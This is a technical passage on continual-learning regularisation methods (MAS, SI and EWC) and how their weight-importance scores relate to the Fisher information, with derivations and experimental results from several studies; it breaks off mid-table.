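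The cancellation had no visible effect on accuracy. Aljundi and colleagues ran both forms three times on each of two pairs of image tasks. Accuracy on the first task fell by an average of 0.51 percentage points with the vector form and 0.50 with the shortcut, with a spread of almost 0.2 in each case. Accuracy on the second task did not differ significantly either. However, forgetting was so low that the effect of a moderately worse importance score might not have shown up.

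Some later work, including Liu and Chang's, describes MAS with the unsquared norm. Its gradient is the gradient of the squared norm divided by twice the length of the output, so inputs with large outputs no longer dominate the average. For a network with a single output, the result is the same as the vector form. The two norms give scores on different scales, so they need different penalty strengths.

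### Why the output and not the loss

Labels affect training only through the loss. The network's output depends only on the input and the weights, so its gradient with respect to the weights can be computed for any input, labelled or not.

The other reason for preferring the output is that the gradient of the loss can be zero after training even when a weight matters. Suppose a network has a single weight $\theta$ and output $\theta x$, and is trained with a squared-error loss on one example, $x=1$ with target 2. Training ends at $\theta=2$, where the prediction is correct and the gradient of the loss is zero, so a score built from that gradient would leave the weight free to change. The gradient of the output is 1, which correctly indicates that changing the weight would make the prediction wrong.

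This argument is weaker against EWC, which squares each example's gradient before averaging, and against SI, which collects gradients while the loss is still falling.

A drawback of ignoring the labels is that MAS is designed to preserve the network's current outputs whether they are right or wrong.

For a classifier, "output" can mean the probabilities or the logits. Benzing thought the paper meant the probabilities, and later learned that the released code seems to use the logits. The argument about vanishing gradients supports using the logits but not the probabilities. Suppose a two-class classifier with a single logit gives the correct class a probability of 0.99. The squared norm of its two probabilities has a gradient of about 0.02 with respect to the logit, while the square of the logit has a gradient of about 9.2. As the classifier becomes more confident, the first gradient shrinks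 towards zero and the second keeps growing.

Benzing points out that adding the same constant to every logit changes the logit version's scores even though it leaves all the predictions unchanged. Liu and Chang also object that this version protects weights that contribute to large negative logits, although these logits barely affect the probabilities.

Neither version was clearly more accurate in Benzing's tests. The best penalty strengths, though, were very far apart:

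| | Permuted MNIST, accuracy (%) | Permuted MNIST, best strength | Split CIFAR-10/100, accuracy (%) | Split CIFAR-10/100, best strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAS on probabilities | 97.3 | 500 | 73.7 | 200 |
| MAS on logits | 97.2 | 0.001 | 73.9 | 0.1 |

### The procedure

1. Train the network on the task, or take one that is already trained, and store its weights as anchors.
2. Choose a set of inputs that resembles what the network should keep handling well. Labels are not needed.
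3. For each input, compute the output, add up the squares of its components, and run one backward pass. Take the absolute value of each weight's gradient as that input's score $s_i$.
4. Update the running average, where $N$ counts the inputs so far, including this one:
$$\bar s_i\;\leftarrow\;\bar s_i+\frac{s_i-\bar s_i}{N}$$
5. When a new task arrives, add the average to the importance left over from earlier tasks, and train with the quadratic penalty.

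Steps 3 and 4 can run at any time before the next task starts, whether during the last epoch of training, on validation data, or while the network is in use. Aljundi (2019), in *Continual Learning in Neural Networks*, adds that the number of inputs need not match the size of the training set. Benzing used 1,000 random training images for permuted MNIST and 500 for Split CIFAR-10/100.

MAS can estimate importance from any chosen inputs, whereas SI can use only the batches it trains on. *A continual learning survey* (2019) mentions this restriction when it reports that SI did worse than EWC on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. Unlike SI, both EWC and MAS can use validation data. For the inputs to MAS, Sodhani and colleagues suggest a fixed unlabelled set for all tasks, a continuing stream, or even the new task's own inputs. The new task's inputs are always available, but they may not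 activate the parts of the network that the old task relies on, and the weights there would then score too low.

Step 3 handles one input at a time, which is slow on hardware built for batches. *A Study on Regularization-Based Continual Learning Methods for Indic ASR* (2025), which applies MAS to speech recognition for Indian languages, averages the squared norm of the logits over a batch, then takes the absolute value of that average's gradient. This is faster, but gradients of opposite sign within the batch cancel, as they do in the batched version of the Fisher that some software libraries use, so the result is no longer the score that the formula defines.

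Between tasks, MAS stores two numbers per weight, the importance and the anchor. Unlike SI, it needs no running sum during training, but it does need the additional pass over the chosen inputs.

### The layer-by-layer variant and Hebb's rule

Aljundi and colleagues also propose a local variant that takes less computation. It treats each layer as a separate network and measures how sensitive the layer's output is to that layer's weights. If every layer keeps producing the same output for the same input, the whole network does too.

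Consider a fully connected layer of ReLU units. Let $y_i$ be the activation of unit $i$ in the layer below, and $\theta_{ij}$ the weight from that unit to unit $j$. The activation of unit $j$ is

$$y_j=\max\Bigl(0,\;\sum_h\theta_{hj}\,y_h\Bigr)$$

The squared norm of the layer's output is the sum of $y_j^2$ over its units, and only one term in that sum contains $\theta_{ij}$. If unit $j$ is active, the derivative of $y_j$ with respect to the weight is $y_i$, so the derivative of $y_j^2$ is $2\,y_i\,y_j$. If unit $j$ is inactive, the derivative is zero, and so is $2\,y_i\,y_j$. The same expression covers both cases, and averaging it over the inputs gives

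$$\Omega_{ij}=\frac2N\sum_{k=1}^{N}y_i^{(k)}\,y_j^{(k)}$$

where $(k)$ marks the activations for input $k$. The factor of 2 can go, since the penalty strength absorbs it. No backward pass is necessary, because the network computes both activations anyway when it processes the input.

This product is also the core of Hebb's rule, a 1949 theory of learning in the brain often summarised as "cells that fire together, wire together". According to the rule, a synapse grows stronger when the cells on both sides of it are active at the same time. In Aljundi and colleagues' variant, joint activity makes a weight harder to change but does not change its value. The average product also differs from a true correlation, because a unit that is strongly active on every input gives high scores to its connections with all other active units, whether or not their activity rises and falls together.

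The local variant forgets more than ordinary MAS: with scores computed from training images, average forgetting over four pairs of tasks was 2.6 percentage points, compared with 0.8 (Aljundi and colleagues round these to 3 and 1). This is likely because the local score ignores later layers. If two units are very active together, the variant restricts changes to the weight between them even when later layers barely use those units.

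### The original experiments

The first tests, from 2018, used AlexNet, an older image classifier that had already been trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Aljundi and colleagues did not count ImageNet as the first task, because computing SI's scores for it would have meant repeating that training from scratch. All the classification tests were task-incremental.

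They began with four pairs drawn from three datasets: flowers, birds and indoor scenes. Averaging their figures over the four pairs gives:

| Training | Forgetting on the first task (points) | Accuracy on the second task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| In sequence, no penalty | 9.6 | 55.4 |
| SI | 1.7 | 53.6 |
| EWC | 1.2 | 53.4 |
| MAS | 0.8 | 53.1 |

MAS forgot least, but it also learned the second task slightly less well than the other methods. The methods that forgot less learned the second task less well throughout the table. A slightly stronger penalty would produce this pattern on its own, so these results don't show that MAS is better at identifying the important weights.

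The eight-task sequence, which covered flowers, scenes, birds, cars, aircraft, human actions, letters and house numbers, is better evidence. Average forgetting with MAS was 0.49 per cent. At the end of the sequence, MAS was more accurate than SI on all eight tasks, including the last. Its average accuracy was 52.7 per cent, compared with 50.5 per cent for SI and about 33 per cent for a network trained without a penalty.

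MAS forgot little, but it learned new tasks much less well. On house numbers, the last task, the unprotected network reached 90 per cent accuracy and MAS reached only 69. Learning without Forgetting, a method that trains the network to keep giving its earlier answers on the new task's images, reached 89 per cent on that task and still averaged 49.5 per cent over all eight. The way the experimenters set the penalty strength may partly explain the weaker learning. They chose the largest value that still allowed acceptable performance on the new task, which favours retention. Aljundi notes that the smallest value with acceptably low forgetting would give a better balance, but finding it requires data from the old tasks.

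The fact-learning test used a network that placed images in an embedding space, a case that EWC's probabilities do not cover. The network placed each image close to the vectors for descriptions such as "person eating pizza", and the tasks shared all its layers, including the last. The data were 28,624 images of 186 facts, split at random into four tasks. The measure was mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right images rank first. Across three splits, MAS scored between 0.27 and 0.29 over the whole dataset, SI 0.24 or 0.25, and training without a penalty between 0.14 and 0.18.

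Aljundi's thesis describes these results as state of the art "at the time of development (2018)". They now matter mainly as the first evidence that importance scores computed without labels can work about as well as those computed with labels.

### Adapting the scores to the data in use

The same network's weights can have very different importances depending on the inputs. Suppose a network has one output, $f=a\,x_1+b\,x_2$, with both weights equal to 1, and receives only two kinds of input, (2, 0) and (0, 1).

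For the input (2, 0), the output is 2. The gradient of $f^2$ with respect to $a$ is $2f x_1=2\cdot2\cdot2=8$, and with respect to $b$ it is zero. For the input (0, 1), the output is 1, the gradient for $b$ is 2, and the gradient for $a$ is zero. The importances are averages of these numbers, weighted by how often each input occurs:

| Share of (2, 0) and (0, 1) | Importance of $a$ | Importance of $b$ |
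|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 7.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 to 9 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

In the first case $a$ receives 36 times as much protection as $b$, and in the second less than half as much. Input size also affects the scores, as well as frequency. With equal shares, $a$ would score 4 and $b$ would score 1, because the larger input enters the shortcut twice, through the gradient and through the output. The vector form would give a ratio of 2 to 1.

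The scores should hardly differ between two datasets that cover the same classes in similar proportions, and Aljundi and colleagues found this in the pairs of image tasks. Forgetting was about 0.8 points whether they computed the scores on training images or on unlabelled test images. The two sets of scores were also nearly identical for the 1,000 weights that scored highest on the training images. The test images had a small advantage because the researchers measured accuracy on those same images.

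In another run of the eight-task sequence, they deliberately computed the importances only on images of a single flower, the Krishna Kamal. By the end, the network's accuracy had fallen by 2 per cent on that flower and by 8 per cent on the flower dataset as a whole. Accuracy on the last task was 84 per cent, compared with 69 per cent without this adaptation. Two other classes gave similar results. Some of the gain on the last task probably came with a loss of accuracy on the six tasks in between, because images of one flower give little information about which weights those tasks need.

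In a second test, the importance scores were computed only on seven facts about people playing sports, taken from the first fact-learning task. After all four tasks, mean average precision on the sports facts was 0.50 with MAS, and close to 0.20 both with SI and without a penalty. MAS also beat SI in the ordinary fact-learning test, so this gap does not isolate the effect of adaptation.

Aljundi and colleagues isolated the effect of the choice of data in a smaller experiment. They divided the first task's test images into two groups of facts and computed the importance scores on one group or the other before training on the second task. Precision on the first group was 0.472 when the scores came from that group and 0.451 when they came from the other. The effect was in the expected direction but small, perhaps because the two groups were random halves of the same task and relied on many of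 the same weights.

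## What the two scores measure in practice, and their link to the Fisher information

SI and MAS start from different ideas, but Benzing argues that in practice both are close to the square root of the diagonal Fisher. In SI's case, the resemblance comes from an error in its running sum, which is mostly gradient noise (the difference between the gradient on a small batch and the gradient on the whole training set) rather than the loss decrease it is supposed to measure. Benzing made these claims in a 2020 preprint and again, under a new title, in *Unifying Importance Based Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (AISTATS 2022).

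### How noise enters SI's sum

Take a single weight. Let $g$ be its gradient on the whole training set and $n$ the noise in the current batch, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weight by $-\eta(g+n)$. SI multiplies this change by the gradient, but the only gradient it has is the same noisy $g+n$, so it records

$$\eta\,(g+n)^2,\qquad\text{on average}\quad \eta\,(g^2+\sigma^2)$$

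To first order, the loss actually decreases by only $\eta g^2$ per step on average. Noise moves the weight the wrong way as often as the right way, so its effect on the loss cancels over many steps. But SI's sum includes the square of the noise, which is never negative and therefore accumulates.

Noise can inflate some scores by a larger factor than others, and adjusting the penalty strength can't correct for that. Suppose two weights both have a true gradient of 0.1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 for one and 1.0 for the other. The expected increments to their scores are 0.02 and 1.01 times the learning rate, so SI scores the noisier weight about 50 times as high, even though both weights lower the loss by the same amount, 0.01 times the learning rate.

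Setting the penalty strength below 1, as Zenke and colleagues suggest, corrects the total but doesn't change the proportions between weights. The later simplification by Zenke and Laborieux, which scores each synapse by the sum of its squared changes, has the same flaw, because a synapse that only jitters back and forth gets a high score.

### From squared noise to a square root

SI's original experiments used Adam, which changes the calculation. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m_t$ of the gradient and another, $v_t$, of the squared gradient:

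$$m_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)(g_t+n_t),\qquad v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)(g_t+n_t)^2$$

It then changes the weight by $-\eta\,m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$, leaving aside a small constant and a correction for the first steps. The usual settings are $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$. Multiplying the change by the batch gradient gives the amount that SI records at step $t$:

$$\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{v_t}}\Bigl[(1-\beta_1)(g_t+n_t)^2+\beta_1\,(g_t+n_t)\,m_{t-1}\Bigr]$$

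Squared noise appears only in the first term. The second term multiplies the current noise by an average of earlier gradients, and because the two are independent, the noise in this term cancels over time. The current batch makes up only a tenth of $m_t$, so Adam also reduces the weight of the squared noise to a tenth.

For the two weights above, with steady gradients and $v_t$ at its long-run average, the expected values per step are as follows, in units of the learning rate:

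| | Noise 0.1 | Noise 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent: real decrease | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Plain gradient descent: SI's increment | 0.020 | 1.010 |
| Adam: real decrease | 0.071 | 0.010 |
| Adam: SI's increment | 0.078 | 0.109 |

Adam takes smaller steps for the noisy weight, so it contributes only a seventh as much to the real decrease in the loss, but SI still gives it the higher score.

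Benzing gets from this expression to the square root with several assumptions. First, the noise dominates, so that $(1-\beta_1)n_t^2$ is much larger than $\beta_1 g_t m_{t-1}$ and the second term can go. With the usual settings, this requires a noise variance well above nine times the squared gradient. In the example, the weight with noise 1.0 satisfies this and the other does not. The derivation also takes the learning rate as constant and ignores the penalty's effect on the updates. What remains, summed over a task that ends at step $T$, is

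$$\omega\approx(1-\beta_1)\,\eta\sum_{t\le T}\frac{(g_t+n_t)^2}{\sqrt{v_t}}=\frac{(1-\beta_1)\,\eta}{\sqrt{v_T}}\sum_{t\le T}\sqrt{\frac{v_T}{v_t}}\,(g_t+n_t)^2$$

The last assumption concerns the sum on the right. Gradients usually shrink during training, so $v_t$ falls and the factor $\sqrt{v_T/v_t}$ rises towards 1. Recent squared gradients therefore count for more than old ones, as they do in $v_T$ itself. If the two weightings are similar enough, the sum is roughly proportional to $v_T$, and

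$$\omega\;\propto\;\frac{v_T}{\sqrt{v_T}}=\sqrt{v_T}$$

The result has to be a root because of how SI's sum scales with the gradients. If every batch gradient that a weight receives doubles, the squares in the sum quadruple and the divisor $\sqrt{v_t}$ doubles, so the sum doubles, whereas a score proportional to the Fisher would quadruple.

The root comes from Adam's divisor, so it should disappear with a different optimiser. Under stochastic gradient descent (plain gradient descent on small batches), with or without momentum, the same reasoning makes SI's sum proportional to the squared gradients summed over training. Benzing tried stochastic gradient descent with momentum on permuted MNIST. Training sometimes diverged, but SI's accuracy was similar to its accuracy with Adam, so its success there does not seem to depend on the root. Benzing's conference slides list the batch size, the learning-rate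 schedule and the optimiser among the conditions the approximation depends on.

### From the squared gradient to the Fisher

$\sqrt{v_T}$ is still not the root of the Fisher. The empirical Fisher squares the gradient of each example and then averages, while $v_T$ averages over a batch and then squares. For a batch of $b$ examples drawn at random with replacement, Benzing derives

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(g+n)^2\bigr]=\frac1b\,\tilde F+\frac{b-1}{b}\,g^2$$

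where $\tilde F$ is the weight's empirical Fisher. The first part is what the argument needs. The second is negligible only if a batch's noise is much larger than the true gradient, which becomes less likely as batches grow. Benzing predicted from this that large batches would harm SI, and an experiment bore the prediction out.

$v_T$ is also an average over roughly the last 1,000 training steps when $\beta_2=0.999$, whereas the Fisher in EWC uses only the final weights. In Benzing's permuted MNIST runs, 1,000 steps is a little over four of the 20 epochs. In the later tasks of Split CIFAR-10/100, which have about 20 steps per epoch for 60 epochs, it is most of the task.

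The remaining step, from the empirical Fisher to the true one, is the weakest. Benzing justifies it by saying that the two agree when the network classifies most training images correctly and confidently. But for the two-class classifier discussed earlier, at a probability of 0.99, the true Fisher was 99 times the empirical one. A penalty only requires the two to be nearly proportional across the weights of one network. That can still be the case, but it needs to be measured.

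Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025), in *Fishers for Free?*, tested how much the gap between $v_T$ and the Fisher matters by replacing the Fisher in EWC with Adam's stored $v_T$. Their tests were task-incremental, and they multiplied the penalty strength by roughly the number of examples used to compute the original Fisher. In their main comparison, $v_T$ did slightly better than the Fisher on all three benchmarks. In a follow-up over five runs, it did slightly worse: 98.6 per cent against 99.6 on Split MNIST, 94.5 against 94.6 on permuted MNIST, and 75.3 against 76.0 on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. Their Fisher is the empirical Fisher, and they used $v_T$ without taking its square root. The results therefore support using $v_T$ in place of the empirical Fisher, but leave open whether the empirical Fisher can stand in for the true Fisher.

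To isolate the effect of squaring after summing, they also tested a score that squared the summed gradient at the end of training, with no running average. It reached 99.5, 95.6 and 75.4 per cent. The order of squaring and summing can matter so little because, when the labels are drawn from the model's own predictions, different examples' gradients are independent and average to zero, so the cross-terms in the squared sum vanish on average. This is not guaranteed with the dataset's labels.

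### Removing the noise, and keeping only the noise

Benzing built three variants of SI to find out which part of the sum makes the method work. Here $\delta_t$ is the change the optimiser makes at step $t$, and $n'_t$ is the noise in a second batch, drawn independently of the first.

- SIU, the unbiased variant, computes the gradient on the second batch and adds up $-(g_t+n'_t)\,\delta_t$. The second batch did not influence the update, so its noise cancels on average.
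- SIB, the bias-only variant, adds up $-(n_t-n'_t)\,\delta_t$, which is the difference between SI and SIU. The true gradient has dropped out of the first factor, so SIB measures noise and not progress on the loss.
- SOS, the second-order variant, uses $\sqrt{v_T}$ as the importance.

SIU and SIB are clipped and divided by squared displacement in the same way as SI, whereas SOS is computed without the division. Like SI, SOS needs no pass over the data after training. Adam's $v_T$ would work for the first task, but from the second task onwards it also includes the penalty's gradients, so SOS keeps a separate average for the task loss alone.

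The first test checks whether the contributions, added up over all weights, equal the decrease in the loss, as they should. On permuted MNIST, SIU's total was almost identical to one computed with the gradient on the full training set, so the second batch removes the bias. SI's total was far larger, with a bias five to six times the size of the unbiased part. Results on CIFAR were similar. Even SIU usually overestimated the decrease, as a first-order sum does when the loss curves upwards, but on the last CIFAR task it slightly underestimated it. Benzing suggests that the strong penalty had pushed the weights into a region where that task's loss curves downwards.

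The second test protects weights with each variant. The figures are average accuracy in per cent, with the penalty strength tuned separately for each:

| Score | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR-10/100 |
|---|---|---|
| SI | 97.2 | 74.4 |
| SIB (noise only) | 97.2 | 75.1 |
| SIU (noise removed) | 96.3 | 72.5 |

SIB protected the old tasks as well as SI did, and slightly better on CIFAR, even though its score doesn't measure which weights lowered the loss. SIU did worse than SI. If SI worked for the reason originally given, SIB should have done badly and SIU at least as well as SI.

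The result for SIB is hard to dispute, but the one for SIU is less conclusive. SIU is right on average, but its estimate for each weight is still noisy because the positive and negative terms in the sum only partly cancel. The near-perfect agreement between totals is weak evidence that the individual estimates are accurate, since their errors average out when millions of weights are added together. SIU may therefore have lost accuracy because its estimates were poor, and not because the real contributions are a poor guide to importance. Scoring each weight with the full training-set gradient would separate the two explanations, but it would take a lot of computation. SIU also remained well ahead of a uniform penalty, which reached 88 per cent on permuted MNIST, so the path does seem to contain useful information, although the experiment shows that SI does not need it.

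The differences are also small, one to two percentage points, and come from two benchmarks with the small networks used in the original SI experiments. For permuted MNIST, Benzing chose the penalty strengths by test-set accuracy, which slightly favours every method, and reports that several settings often did about equally well. For CIFAR, Benzing chose them on separate validation data, then evaluated ten runs on the test set. SIU did best on CIFAR without re-initialising the network between tasks, while SI and SIB did best with it, so the CIFAR comparison reflects re-initialisation as well as the scores.

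### How closely SI follows the root

On permuted MNIST, the correlation between SI and SOS across the weights was almost 1. SIB matched SOS much better than SIU did, which is expected if the noise creates the resemblance. Benzing's plots of 100,000 randomly chosen weights are consistent with this. The plots are a stricter check than the correlations because they show whether the points fall on a straight line through the origin, as they must if the two scores are proportional.

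On MNIST, dividing by the squared displacement had almost no effect on the match, because most weights moved so little that the damping term of 0.1 made up nearly the whole denominator. On CIFAR, with a damping term of 0.001, the division lowered the correlation on the first task from about 0.99 to 0.9.

On the later CIFAR tasks the correlation fell further. The cause is the penalty, which the derivation leaves out. After re-initialisation, weights start far from their anchors, so a strong penalty can outweigh the task's own gradient and make many of the sums negative. Benzing tested this explanation by setting the penalty strength to zero and, separately, by not re-initialising the network, which allowed a weaker penalty. Each change brought the correlation back close to 1.

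The first CIFAR task also provides some evidence against the claim that noise accounts for everything. Before the division, SIU correlated with SOS about as strongly as SI and SIB did, because of a few weights with very high scores. Without the top 5 per cent of weights by SIU score, its correlation with SOS dropped to 0.5, while the same procedure left SI and SIB at 0.9. In that task, a small group of weights had true gradients large enough to outweigh the noise, and a penalty constrains these weights most strongly.

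Independent tests of the bias are scarce. In the closest one, *Affect and Effect*, Peire, Li and Schuller (2026) used Adam to train a small convolutional network to recognise emotions from recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG), treating each person as a separate task. As they reduced the batch size, the gradient's variance and SI's sum rose together, with correlations of 0.939 and 0.909 on their two datasets. MAS scores depended less on batch size, with a correlation of 0.656 on one dataset and close to zero on the other. These results fit the squared-noise explanation. However, for a fixed number of epochs, smaller batches also mean more steps, which add terms to SI's sum and would raise it even if the noise stayed the same. Peire and colleagues did not run SIU or SIB, so the evidence that noise alone protects old tasks still comes from the original experiments.

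### Why MAS also resembles the root

MAS has no running sum for noise to inflate, so its link to the Fisher needs a separate argument. Benzing starts from the version that uses predicted probabilities. Let $q_k$ be the probability of class $k$ for some input. The score of a weight $\theta$ on that input is

$$\left|\frac{\partial\lVert q\rVert^2}{\partial\theta}\right|=2\left|\sum_k q_k\frac{\partial q_k}{\partial\theta}\right|\approx 2\,q_{\text{top}}\left|\frac{\partial q_{\text{top}}}{\partial\theta}\right|$$

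The approximation keeps only the most probable class. This is reasonable after successful training, when the network gives one class nearly all the probability.

The next quantity is the average absolute gradient, which Benzing calls AF. Its definition is that of the Fisher with an absolute value in place of the square. For one input, averaging over labels drawn from the model's predictions gives

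$$\text{AF}=\sum_k q_k\left|\frac{\partial\log q_k}{\partial\theta}\right|=\sum_k\left|\frac{\partial q_k}{\partial\theta}\right|$$

Benzing again keeps only the top class, which makes the MAS score equal to $2q_{\text{top}}$ times AF. If the top probability lies between 0.5 and 1, $2q_{\text{top}}$ varies at most twofold, so the two scores should be nearly proportional.

The top class cannot dominate this second sum, though. Probabilities add up to 1, so whatever the top class gains, the others lose, and its term is never more than half the total. With two classes the exact relation is

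$$\text{MAS}=(2q_{\text{top}}-1)\,\text{AF}$$

At a probability of 0.99 the factor is 0.98, and at 0.75 it is 0.5. The scores are nearly proportional when the network is confident, but as it becomes less sure, they stop being proportional sooner than Benzing's factor suggests.

The last step replaces the gradient's mean absolute value with its root mean square. If a weight's gradients follow a normal distribution centred near zero, the mean absolute value is about 0.80 times the root mean square. For a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values, the factor is about 0.71. The exact factor doesn't matter as long as it is the same for every weight, which requires the weights' gradients to have similarly shaped distributions.

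This condition can fail when the network is more confident on some inputs than on others. In a two-class network with a single logit, consider a weight that affects the logit equally on every input where it is active, and suppose the network gives its preferred class probability $p$ on all of those inputs. AF divided by the root of the Fisher is then $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.6 at $p=0.9$ and 0.2 at $p=0.99$. Relative to the root of the Fisher, AF therefore gives a weight used on the less certain inputs three times as much protection as one used on the more certain inputs.

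The assumptions were largely accurate in Benzing's networks. MAS correlated almost perfectly with its top-class approximation and similarly well with AF. Its correlation with the square root of the Fisher was about 0.9 on permuted MNIST and close to 1 on every CIFAR task. These comparisons used the true Fisher, with labels from the model's predictions, so they do not rely on the doubtful step in the argument for SI. The correlations for the logit version of MAS were close to 1 on CIFAR and slightly weaker on MNIST, though Liu and Chang point out that its scores do not vanish on confident predictions as the Fisher's do.

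Even a correlation of 0.9 between MAS and the square root of the Fisher does not on its own show that MAS follows the root rather than the Fisher itself. Numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, have a correlation of 0.97 with their own squares. Importance scores are usually much more uneven, which makes a root and its square easier to tell apart.

Benzing also used the scores to protect parameters, and AF and the root of the Fisher performed similarly to MAS on the two benchmarks. The best penalty strengths on permuted MNIST were 500 for MAS, 200 for AF and 2 for the root, so scores that are nearly proportional can still be on very different scales.

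### What the square root changes

Taking a root leaves the ranking of the weights unchanged but makes their protection more even. A 100:1 ratio of importances becomes 10:1.

If the most important weights keep the same protection, taking the square root of the importance scores leaves the network less free to learn. Suppose, extending the spring example from the start to two weights, that the new task's loss has a curvature of 1 in each weight and the penalty has a curvature of 10 in the more important one. That weight moves 9 per cent of the way to the value that is best for the new task. With an importance ratio of 100:1, the penalty's curvature in the less important weight is 0.1, and that weight moves 91 per cent of the way. The square root reduces the ratio to 10:1, which raises that curvature to 1, and the weight moves only 50 per cent of the way.

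The root also makes protection depend on how the network is parameterized. This follows from the definitions rather than from experiments. Multiplying all the weights coming into a ReLU unit, including its bias, by a positive number $k$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $k$ leaves the network's function unchanged, as does the rescaling of whole layers described earlier.

Consider an incoming weight $w$ with gradient $g$ and Fisher $F$. In the rescaled network its value is $w'=kw$. A change of $d$ in the old weight has the same effect on the output as a change of $kd$ in the new one, so the new gradient is $g/k$ and the new Fisher is $F/k^2$. The penalties for these equivalent changes are

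$$F'\,(kd)^2=\frac{F}{k^2}\,k^2d^2=F\,d^2,\qquad \sqrt{F'}\,(kd)^2=\frac{\sqrt F}{k}\,k^2d^2=k\,\sqrt F\,d^2$$

The Fisher penalty is the same as before, and the root penalty is $k$ times as large. For an outgoing weight, $k$ becomes $1/k$, so its root penalty shrinks by the same factor. With $F=4$, $d=0.1$ and $k=2$, the numbers are:

| | Original network | Rescaled, incoming weight | Rescaled, outgoing weight |
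|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Equivalent change | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Fisher penalty | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Root penalty | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

A root penalty is the same for both weights in the original network. In the rescaled network, it penalizes the change to the incoming weight four times as strongly, although neither change is more harmful than before.

The MAS penalty depends on how the weights are scaled. When a weight is scaled up by $k$, its MAS score shrinks by exactly $k$, because the score is the size of a gradient, but it would have to shrink by $k^2$ to offset the larger squared displacement in the penalty. SI divides by the squared displacement, which corrects for scale only if displacements grow with the weights. They do not under Adam, because the size of its steps hardly depends on the scale of a weight's gradients, so a weight with twice the scale does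 not travel twice as far. A large damping term removes what is left of the correction.

The squared gradient has a direct justification that the square root lacks. Wiest shows that penalising the squared first-order change in any quantity, such as the loss on each old example, gives a penalty built from averaged squared gradients. Benzing accepts that the square root has no clear theoretical interpretation, and attributes the success of SI and MAS to the information they share with the Fisher.

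An appendix does offer one possible reason for a root. EWC's Laplace approximation treats the weights at the end of training as the exact optimum. If the position of the optimum is itself uncertain, that uncertainty adds to the variance of the posterior. Write $s$ for the running average of the squared batch gradient. The usual variance is the inverse of the curvature, about $1/(bs)$ for batches of $b$ examples. For the extra variance, Benzing borrows a model by Aitchison that derives Adam from Bayesian filtering, a method for updating uncertain estimates as data arrive, and which gives $\eta/\sqrt s$. Importance is the inverse of the total:

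$$\Omega=\frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{bs}+\dfrac{\eta}{\sqrt s}}=\frac{b\,s}{1+b\,\eta\sqrt s}$$

When $b\eta\sqrt s$ is small, the importance is proportional to $s$, as in EWC. When it is large, the 1 in the denominator is negligible and the importance approaches $\sqrt s/\eta$, which is proportional to the square root of $s$. With a batch size of 100 and a learning rate of 0.001, the transition occurs when $\sqrt s$ is about 10, so only very large gradients would reach the square-root regime. Benzing states that the permuted MNIST and CIFAR experiments do not quite reach it, so the argument cannot explain why a square root worked in them.

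## When the training path misjudges weights

Gradient noise inflates SI's sum in every training run, but the failures in this section depend on the starting weights, the batch size, the optimiser and the order of the tasks. Some follow from simple arithmetic, and some are supported by experiments. The explanation for the effect of task order is a hypothesis that the data only partly support.

### Pretrained weights that barely move

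A pretrained network may already contain the features that a new task needs. Aljundi and colleagues pointed out that SI underestimates the importance of weights that such a network uses but that training hardly changes. If a weight starts at the best value for the new task and stays there, its contribution is zero, so SI leaves it unprotected even if a small change would ruin performance on the task.

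It is less obvious why small movements should cause trouble. With a diagonal Hessian, dividing by the squared displacement gives $\tfrac12H_{ii}$ whether the distance moved, $d$, is large or tiny. The damping term spoils this:

$$\Omega_i=\tfrac12H_{ii}\,\frac{d^2}{d^2+\xi}$$

The fraction is the share of the proper score that the weight keeps. For the two damping values in the original CIFAR and permuted MNIST experiments, it comes to:

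| Distance moved | $\xi=0.001$ | $\xi=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 9% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 91% |

Maltoni and Lomonaco (2018) encountered the same dependence on distance in *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios*. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them on CORe50, a set of images of 50 objects, with ten classes in the first round and five in each later one. Most weights moved farther in the first round, when the network adapted from ImageNet to CORe50, than in later rounds. To compensate, they multiplied the first round's SI scores by a smaller constant than the later rounds' scores and capped the total. EWC doesn't have this dependence because it uses only the final weights. Maltoni and Lomonaco chose the constants by trial and didn't report accuracy for the same setup with equal constants, so the size of the problem is unclear.

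Accuracy figures suggest that the fault has a moderate effect. *A continual learning survey* included experiments on two task sequences, both starting from a pretrained AlexNet. On ten groups of species from the iNaturalist photographs, the best average accuracy was 51.8 per cent for SI, 54.0 for EWC and 54.6 for MAS. On the sequence of eight datasets that Aljundi and colleagues had used, it was 43.4 for SI, 42.0 for EWC and 45.7 for MAS. MAS beat SI both times, as expected, but SI beat EWC on the second sequence, even though EWC should also be free of this fault.

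The weights at risk are those that have a high MAS or Fisher score but a tiny displacement and an SI score near zero, all computed for the same network. If there are many, MAS or Fisher scores are the better choice. Given suitable inputs, they can also cover the pretraining task.

### Weights that leave and come back

A weight can also help reduce the loss during training and still end at its starting value. Its displacement is then zero, so the denominator equals the damping term.

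This can happen on a simple quadratic loss if the weights interact. Take two weights with the curvature matrix

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and a minimum at (0, 0), and start training at (1, 0). The second weight is already at its final value, but while the first weight is at 1, the gradient for the second is 0.8. Gradient descent with very small steps therefore pushes the second weight down to about −0.34, and it returns to zero as the first weight approaches its own minimum.

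The general formula that Zenke and colleagues derived for quadratic losses gives the contributions. The eigenvalues are 1.8, along the direction (1, 1), and 0.2, along (1, −1). Each direction adds the same amount to both weights, while the cross term between the directions has opposite signs:

$$\omega_1=0.225+0.025+0.09=0.34,\qquad \omega_2=0.225+0.025-0.09=0.16$$

Together they make 0.5, which is the whole initial loss. Dividing by the squared displacement, 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second, plus the damping term gives:

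| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
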